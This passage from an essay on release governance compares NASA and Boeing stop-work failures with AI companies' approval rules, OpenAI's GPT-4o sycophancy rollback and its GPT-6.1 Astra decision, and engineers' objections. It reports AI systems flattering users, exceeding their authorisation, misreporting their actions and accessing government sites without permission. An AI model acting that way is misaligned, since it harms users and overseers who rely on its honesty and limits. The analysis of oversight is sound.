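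NASA had also let a finding that should have blocked launches become advisory. In July 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an earlier flight, managers placed a formal constraint on launches. The booster project's manager then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight.

The engineers presented weaker evidence that evening than was available. The commission found O-ring damage on all four previous flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because the commission knew the results when it divided the flights into warm and cold. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and the discussion centred on the flights with damage. The pattern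 was much harder to see without the undamaged flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had together examined O-ring damage after earlier flights, judged it acceptable and launched again. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. On the evening before the launch, the managers asked for the kind of numerical evidence NASA usually expected, and the engineers' case looked weak, partly because one warm flight had also suffered damage. Vaughan concluded that the managers made a terrible mistake while following the rules, and she rejected the simpler account in which they knew the danger and overruled the people who understood it.

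Vaughan explains much better why sensible people had kept flying with a damaged seal. Her account also suggests that a veto for engineers would not have been enough, because Thiokol's engineers had accepted the risk on earlier flights. But they did object on the evening before Challenger's last launch, and a veto would have stopped it. NASA's usual demand for evidence doesn't fully excuse the managers, because they demanded stronger evidence for waiting than for flying.

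The shuttle's record was also less reassuring than it looked. All 24 previous missions had returned safely, but if each had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row.

NASA repeated part of this pattern with Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. Earlier shuttles had lost foam and returned safely, and managers had come to regard foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. In effect, the managers wanted proof of serious damage before they would get the pictures that might have shown it. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven.

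The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had again had to prove that something was unsafe. It also criticised the pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, a date NASA headquarters had promoted with a countdown screensaver. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for explaining the strike, but the deadline was after the next launch.

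### Conditions that make stopping work

People seem to use their authority to stop work most when they have little to lose by it and someone responds quickly. A Toyota worker gets help within seconds, and an operator at the water utility could hand over a job without defending the decision. Boeing's ODA members had more formal power but could wait nearly a year for an answer after reporting undue pressure. The nurses in Michigan's infection programme also had an easy case to make, because they could see a missing gown and the doctor could put one on at once.

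The evidence here comes from case studies and surveys, and the jobs differ in important ways. Stopping an assembly line may interrupt production for only seconds, so it is unsurprising that workers do it more often than engineers stop a launch at a review. AI companies can't make a delayed launch that minor, but they could make it easy to raise the alarm and give someone a fixed time to resolve the problem before the launch stops by default.

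The burden of proof probably matters most when the possible loss is very large. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as a stop, any objection with more than a 1% chance of being right justifies stopping. Requiring proof that the product is unsafe in effect raises that threshold to nearly 100%. The Challenger engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe, but they did not need proof to justify stopping it.

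Those who want to proceed can't offer certainty either. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. If NASA had required this and counted only complete missions as trials, it could never have flown the shuttle. A workable rule has to specify in advance what evidence is enough, including tests of individual parts, and what happens if that evidence is missing. Error budgets do this for outages. Challenger and Columbia show what can go wrong without such a rule, but investigators chose both cases because they ended in disaster. Engineers presumably also had to argue against flying in many meetings before missions that returned safely.

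Someone outside the chain of command responsible for the schedule should also decide when work may restart. The Columbia board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, that would have to approve any exception to the agency's engineering requirements. This makes sense because a manager who will answer for a missed date has a reason to find the evidence sufficient. But the board based its recommendation on its investigation and had no comparison of similar programmes with and without such an authority.

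More recent evidence from Boeing allows a rough comparison between company employees and FAA inspectors. The FAA took over issuing the final certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Its inspectors made Boeing book inspections in advance, so the company could no longer present an aircraft without notice and press for a quick signature. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) had comparable production quality findings whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the job to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. This suggests that a company's own employees can do the work properly, at least while the regulator checks similar aircraft in alternate weeks.

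## Who can block a release at an AI company

The largest AI developers have written rules for releasing models that might be dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose policies set *capability thresholds*. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the precautions are good enough, and that person is rarely the tester who found the problem.

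### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of severe risk: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads reports on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release.

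The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Nothing suggests that they have ever dropped a member for objecting, but members know that these leaders decide whether to reappoint them. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to be independent for much the same reason.

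The board has more power than the advisers. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This power gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a change to its corporate structure that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed in return for 20 concessions. The company that builds and sells the models is now a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and a nonprofit foundation controls it.

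The committee, which now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, may require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release. It can therefore block a release, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise against one. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, examined how well OpenAI had kept to these terms.

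The committee has delayed releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear from the word "requested" whether the company had to comply or chose to.

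The committee may not have the time and staff to use its power well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. The company must provide the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement governing this and the contract defining what the committee can approve or refuse are both secret. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board. They may be able to keep the two roles separate, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

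The power to halt releases also does little about decisions made earlier. In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed such tests three days later. Whether anyone told the committee about these problems at the time isn't public.

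An employee who thinks the chief executive has made the wrong decision has no right of appeal under the framework's decision-making rules. Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. But a decision to accept a risk is not a violation if the person who made it was authorized to do so. The board can reverse the decision, so the employee's best hope is that the committee reviews it without an appeal or hears about the objection some other way.

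In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless the company adds sufficient safeguards. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking this commitment, but it judges for itself which risks are acceptable, and the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Someone who objects to a release can cite the commitment but still has to persuade the people who decide under the Preparedness Framework.

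Some critics want to change who can block a release at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges the company to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which responds to an earlier version of the framework, proposes requiring all four groups involved to approve a potentially risky release.

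Giving each group a veto would stop many more releases, including harmless ones. Suppose each group, deciding alone, would block 30% of harmful releases and 5% of harmless ones. If all four must approve a release and they judge independently, the company blocks 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of the harmful releases and 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the harmless ones. Real groups share managers and evidence, so the increases would be smaller. The vetoes are worthwhile for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, since a mistake would be so much worse than a delay, but they are harder to justify for every minor update.

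### What other developers have put in writing

At Anthropic, a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in release decisions alongside the chief executive. The officer therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, but how much this matters in practice depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

| Who | Role in a release | Effect of an objection |
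|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation | Advisory |
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Makes the final decision | Stops the release unless the board reverses the decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety decisions and may halt a release | Blocking |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Weigh the risks against the benefits | Stops the release if they agree |
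| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve the risk report if the argument relies heavily on competitors | Blocking in that case |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also left the decision to management in the frameworks they published in early 2025. Google DeepMind could make a model that had reached a threshold generally available only after an internal governance body found its safety case adequate. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving a recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. All three companies may have changed these arrangements since.

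xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A numerical limit can work like Google's error budget and stop a release without an argument about who is right. It gives testers little protection, however, if management can raise the limit after a model has failed.

These rules mostly concern catastrophes. For example, OpenAI's legal framework defines severe harm to include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The imaginary company's chatbot, which congratulates people on stopping their medicine, might never reach a panel like the Safety Advisory Group. The company would have to catch the problem in its ordinary launch process, as OpenAI would have had to in April 2025.

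### Why OpenAI released the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update was a fairly routine release. OpenAI had already updated the model several times and expected the new changes to be subtle, so it didn't announce them in advance. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward during training. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

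The company's tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. It also tested for deception and *hallucination* (making things up), but used those results more to track progress than to stop launches. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the hands-on tests did not explicitly cover it. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

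The update had scored well, but expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI's decision-makers considered holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" but released it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company has since said this was the wrong decision, but has not said who made it or how senior they were.

The positive user reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model had been trained partly to win good ratings. A flattering model would probably do well whether or not its advice was good. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a source other than user ratings.

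Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 6 bad ones and 18 sound ones, so 6 of the 24 updates that worried them, or 25%, would be bad.

If users like 80% of good updates but only 20% of bad ones, then their liking this update lowers the chance that it is bad from 25% to about 8%. If the bad updates are flattering and users like them as much as good ones, the chance stays at 25%. The decision-makers seem to have treated the A/B test as if it could distinguish good updates from flattering ones.

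Even 8% might have justified a short delay. OpenAI had no announced release date and would have lost little by spending a few more days finding out what bothered the testers. But if experts think something is slightly off about most updates, a company that waits for every doubt to clear would release very little. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

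Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and then it started the rollback.

OpenAI later promised to block launches over such behaviour, and also over hallucination, deception and unreliability. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would stop a launch because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. On paper this is a large improvement, because an objector no longer needs a number to support the objection. But someone still has to decide how strong an impression must be to block a launch, and OpenAI didn't promise to let the testers decide.

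### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a harder commercial choice in September 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing tasks without human help. OpenAI planned to use the new model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex from October.

The evidence against the model was also more definite. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether it stayed within its authorisation, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Jain said in a statement that the model had become more persistent, which was useful, but that OpenAI had to balance this against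 unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against release | Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Worse results than its predecessor in two evaluations, and concerns from researchers |
| Evidence for release | Good test scores and positive reactions from users | An expected major improvement in working without human help |
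| Formal status of the finding | Advisory | Not public, though OpenAI said the model missed its bar |
| Commercial cost of stopping | Probably small, for an unannounced routine update | Probably much larger, for a flagship model planned for October |
| Who decided | Not public | Not public, though the head of safety systems explained the decision |
| Result | Released, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

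OpenAI went ahead with a release when it had little to lose by stopping and stopped one when it had a lot to lose, so the potential loss alone can't explain the two decisions. The difference in evidence probably matters a great deal, since it is easier to defend a delay with two worse test results than with a feeling. Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids the need for an agreed pass mark, which ethics workers often lacked. A company can agree that a new model must not be more deceptive than the old one without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable.

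Under such a comparison, a new model that often misreports its actions would pass if its predecessor did so equally often. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI also has a fixed limit, or whether a worse score automatically blocks a release. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" could refer to a written threshold or to a judgement made after researchers had objected.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A successor with similar skills and a habit of exceeding its instructions could do far more damage than a chatbot that praises bad ideas, and OpenAI might not be able to undo that damage by withdrawing the model.

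OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the Astra announcement. Releasing a model with the same fault a few weeks later would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI might have made the same decision under less scrutiny, but this case can't show that it would have.

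The decision may have cost OpenAI less than headlines about a cancelled flagship suggest. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models in the week before the decision, so customers already had new products to use. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, whereas Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model. The difference affects the cost, because a company loses much less if it can soon sell an improved version of the model.

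The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. It also shows that researchers' concerns could reach people with the power to act. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on severe risks, but it isn't public whether Sam Altman decided, whether Jain could have stopped the release alone, or whether the board's committee was involved. A safety official who can refuse a release has much more authority than one who has to persuade the chief executive, even if the result here is the same.

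On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter default for training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI capability. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. Those who want to proceed would have to make their case first, whereas the Challenger engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The rule's effectiveness would depend largely on who can reject a weak safety case.

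### Releases before the required review

A review can also fail because a company deploys the model before the review is complete. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was an internal body that reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

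TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent. She thought the company needed safety processes that people followed reliably as the technology became more powerful. Her concern is sensible because a harmless exception can make the next one seem normal, as it did at NASA.

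The case also shows a gap in the approval rules. A developer can require its own staff to wait for a review, but a partner with access to the model may release it first. To prevent this, the developer would need a contract that requires the partner to wait, or it would need to withhold the model until the review is complete.

Evidence about a second OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, also accused Altman of dishonesty about that launch. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct, but Molo had asked him to assume the claim was true, so his opinion doesn't help establish it.

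KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders, to enrich themselves, had let its for-profit business overshadow its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether either model skipped a review. Campbell's account deserves more weight than Molo's, since she worked on safety at the company and testified under oath. She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, which makes her seem less partisan.

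A company can also be late in updating its own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached a Critical level, because such models would need safeguards it had not yet specified. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it already needed them. OpenAI slowed down while it worked on the safeguards, but it was also preparing a launch, and testers had no agreed standard to hold it to.

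### How safety teams lose authority

Safety staff can lose influence without being overruled if their company dissolves their team or divides up its work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

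OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether what remains is still a team.

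Who can assess a model as a whole matters more than the label. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all of a model's risks. One specialist might find a model's cyber skills worrying but tolerable, another might think the same of its tendency to deceive, and both could approve it even though the combination was dangerous. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still combine their findings. The new arrangement may also help specialists learn about problems sooner, because they work inside technical teams instead of receiving finished reports.

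OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported reorganisation, which is fairly good evidence that the change had not left safety staff powerless. But their leadership was unsettled that year. The company hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February, and its previous head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Objectors need to know whom to go to and whether that person will support them, and they have to learn this again each time the leadership changes.

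OpenAI had dissolved two other safety teams in 2024. The *superalignment* team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The other team worked on readiness for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Campbell, a member of the AGI readiness team, left after it was disbanded. She testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined in 2021 and gradually became more like a product company.

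Kolter told the court that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research and that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. That is a large staff compared with the ethics teams in earlier studies, some of which had only one person. But the headcount doesn't show how many of them can delay a release or how much computing power they get for tests.

The best-known dispute over safety resources was about computing power. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down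 its requests for more.

The promise was easier to break because it was vague. It didn't specify how much computing power the team would receive in any one year, so the company could always argue that the rest would come later. The promised amount also became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total increased tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

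Under the Preparedness Framework, the leaders who decide whether to release a model also decide how much money and staff to give the framework. They could weaken an inconvenient test by underfunding it, even without meaning to, and then truthfully report that nobody had found a serious problem. A company could make this harder by stating how much staff and computing time it will give testers each quarter and letting the board's safety committee see what the testers actually received.

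## What engineers do when they object, and what it costs them

Most engineers have no formal power over a release. When the people in charge decide to go ahead, an engineer who still objects can keep arguing, avoid the work or leave. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had developed at work, and interviews with 21 of them. Participants described their concerns in their own words. Military uses came up most often, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

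### From a suggested fix to a resignation

Engineers usually risk the least when they object by proposing a technical fix. One interviewee noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. Because several crane accidents had been well publicised, his employer investigated thoroughly and traced the problem to a data entry error.

On another project, the same engineer had to round down the GPS coordinates of properties, which he thought would wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. He suggested marking properties near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. He spoke up both times, so his courage can't explain the different outcomes. Accurate crane simulations mattered to the business, while the client saw nothing to gain from more accurate insurance decisions.

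A manager can also agree with an objection and still reject the fix. Another engineer's manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager accepted that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

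Some engineers had more success when they argued from the company's interests. A researcher worried that a facial identification system, which works out who is in a picture, would lead to surveillance. He persuaded managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by pointing out that the team had too few people for the harder project. The staffing argument would no longer work if the company hired more people.

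Asking for reassignment protects the engineer's conscience but usually doesn't stop the project. "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it," one respondent wrote. It helped that this engineer was senior and had plenty of other projects to choose from. Another respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, which presumably made asking much easier.

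Others slowed down without telling anyone. One respondent, asked to build a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately made a poor one. Another only pretended to complete the task. Managers never hear these objections, so they can't consider them when deciding on a release. Secretly doing poor work could also be dangerous in a product that people rely on, since the company may ship the work without knowing it is bad.

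An ultimatum is much riskier. An engineer working on hospital software believed that managers were rushing out an update and endangering patients. He refused to go along with it and told his manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. He had no formal authority to stop the release, so he had to risk his job to get the review that a blocking finding would have triggered automatically.

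Engineers mostly resigned after other attempts had failed. The one who objected to the insurance feature quit when his manager threatened him. The engineer whose privacy fix was rejected also resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought his departure had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing it. But a respondent who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly.

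Some evidence suggests that colleagues prefer the gentler approaches. PE magazine's *The Power of Resisting an Unethical Request* (2025) describes a survey of 188 people who had worked with professional engineers, followed by interviews with 40 of them. Respondents thought engineers handled an unethical request most competently when they asked questions and explained the problem. They rated threats and resignations lower, except as a last resort after a serious lapse. The study did not measure whether the objections stopped anything. It supports starting with questions when there is time, but an engineer who learns of a danger the day before a launch may have to refuse immediately.

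### What decided the outcome

Widder and colleagues found that objections were harder to win the more of the business they called into question. The crane problem was a bug, and fixing it helped everyone. The insurance and tracking disputes concerned features that a client or manager had requested. An interviewee at a payday lender objected to the company's whole business, but saw no point in threatening to quit unless the founders shut it down, because he expected them to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

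The tester at the imaginary company can describe the chatbot's harm as a small problem or a large one. If she says the model makes a mistake about prescription medicine, she is reporting a bug. If she says the mistake comes from the encouraging tone the company wanted, she is questioning the point of the update. The second description may be more accurate, but managers will probably welcome it much less.

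Money affected how far people were willing to go. One interviewee had received life insurance money after their father died and no longer needed the salary. Others mentioned savings, a lack of debt, or parents who had promised to help. People with dependants or medical conditions found it easier to persuade themselves that they had no choice.

Many foreign engineers in the United States also risk having to leave the country if they lose their jobs. They hold H-1B visas, which depend on their having an employer, so they have to find another job quickly to stay. Suppose two engineers each have six months' savings and would need three months to find work, but one has a visa that gives her only two months. The other could live on savings until finding work, but she would have to leave before she found a job, however much she had saved.

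Being hard to replace also helped. One interviewee was working on a model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt. He was the only person on the project with serious software skills, and he doubted that the others could have deployed the model after he left. Engineers on a large team with good documentation have much less of this leverage.

Even people who kept their jobs or could afford to leave sometimes suffered badly. One interviewee was so distressed by what an employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after a failed attempt to raise a concern. In the aid sector, a director told an interviewee who had objected that "your career here is like pretty much over".

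The study's cases are good evidence of what can happen to an objector, but not of how often it happens. Participants volunteered because they had a story to tell, and people who objected successfully in a two-minute conversation may not have thought it worth reporting. Interviewees may also have remembered their own behaviour as braver or clearer than it was. Only one worked for a large technology company at the time, and many were contractors.

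### Who feels able to act

In a more recent survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) questioned 217 software practitioners, of whom 123 reported at least some ethical problems in their employer's software. Of these, 61% felt that their opinions on such problems were valued. A quarter could rarely or never intervene when they noticed one. Among those who answered a question about telling senior colleagues, 27% said doing so rarely or never influenced the final product.

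The survey results are less bleak than the interviews, probably because the survey included minor problems as well as ones that drove people to resign. "Intervene" could also mean anything from filing a bug report to stopping a launch. Of the 22 respondents who said release deadlines came first at their company, 14 thought this interfered with ethics. That fits the accounts of AI ethics staff, but the sample is very small.

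Women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that their opinions counted. But Olson and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effects of sex, race and country, because the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. They recruited respondents through a paid survey site, so the percentages may not apply to the industry as a whole, let alone to leading AI companies.

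The job market has also changed since Widder and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2022. One of their interviewees argued that engineers had a special duty to be stubborn about ethics because they could always find work, even after the 2008 financial crash. That is harder to believe now. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that the petition responded to growing layoffs in the industry, including 8,000 at Meta. Engineers who expect job cuts have a good reason to avoid being seen as difficult.

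Some AI researchers are in a much stronger position. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing scarce researchers. Her article appeared in an outlet sympathetic to unions and relies on organisers, who have an interest in sounding powerful. But a company would plausibly hesitate to dismiss someone whom a rival would hire the same week.

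Technology companies often give staff shares that *vest*, or become their property, over several years, and people who leave early usually lose the rest. An engineer who expects $200,000 in shares in each of the next three years would give up $600,000 by resigning today, although a new employer may replace some of it. Shares that have already vested make resigning easier because they are savings, so an early employee may easily afford a resignation that would be painful for someone who joined last year. Steinhorn mentions high pay and stock options as reasons why technology workers have rarely formed unions, but there seems to be little direct evidence on how often AI staff stay quiet to keep their unvested shares.

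Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, went through several of the stages that Widder and colleagues describe. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced a classified military contract in April, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. Steinhorn reports that her employment contract barred her for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, and that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses after she made hers public.

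### Why it helps to object together

A company can dismiss one engineer for refusing and carry on much as before. Suppose it is willing to dismiss at most five people over a dispute. Someone who refuses alone may well be dismissed, but if 250 people refuse together, their average risk is at most 2%. The company also faces a much larger loss, because the remaining staff can cover for one missing colleague but not for 250.

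Organisers are easier to identify than the people who sign last, so they face more risk than the average signer. Everyone would prefer to join after hundreds of others have, so a campaign may never begin even if most staff support it. It helps if people can find out privately how many colleagues agree with them before they take a public risk.

In February 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing a military contract without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he posted a message in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote privately to people who had reacted, and within a day or two about 250 staff had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

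Turner chose Dean because he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might change course to keep ten who were hard to replace, or perhaps Dean alone. The arithmetic is reasonable. If a contract is worth 100 to the company and each ordinary departure costs it 1, it would take 100 departures to offset the contract, but only ten if losing each senior person costs it 10.

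The theory was never properly tested. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but there is no public sign that he threatened to resign over Google's own contract. He left the company in August for reasons that aren't public. A strategy that depends on a few stars can also fail if they have other priorities.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

The best-known successful objection was to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, as The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* recounts, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. It also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

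Google removed those promises in February 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Some 20 directors and vice-presidents signed under their own names, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

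Fewer signatures are only part of the explanation. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A current researcher said that many colleagues had not heard about the contract. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. These conditions all changed between the two campaigns, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

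The 2018 protest may still have had an effect eight years later. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, and that the brief signed by Dean and other researchers had added to their doubts. Turner quotes this as evidence that staff pressure had made the deal harder, but the pressure did not prevent the deal.

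OpenAI conceded more. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that more than 600 employees of the two companies signed an open letter asking both to refuse the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI signed a deal anyway. After dissent among staff, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Because customers were protesting too, the concession can't be credited to staff alone.

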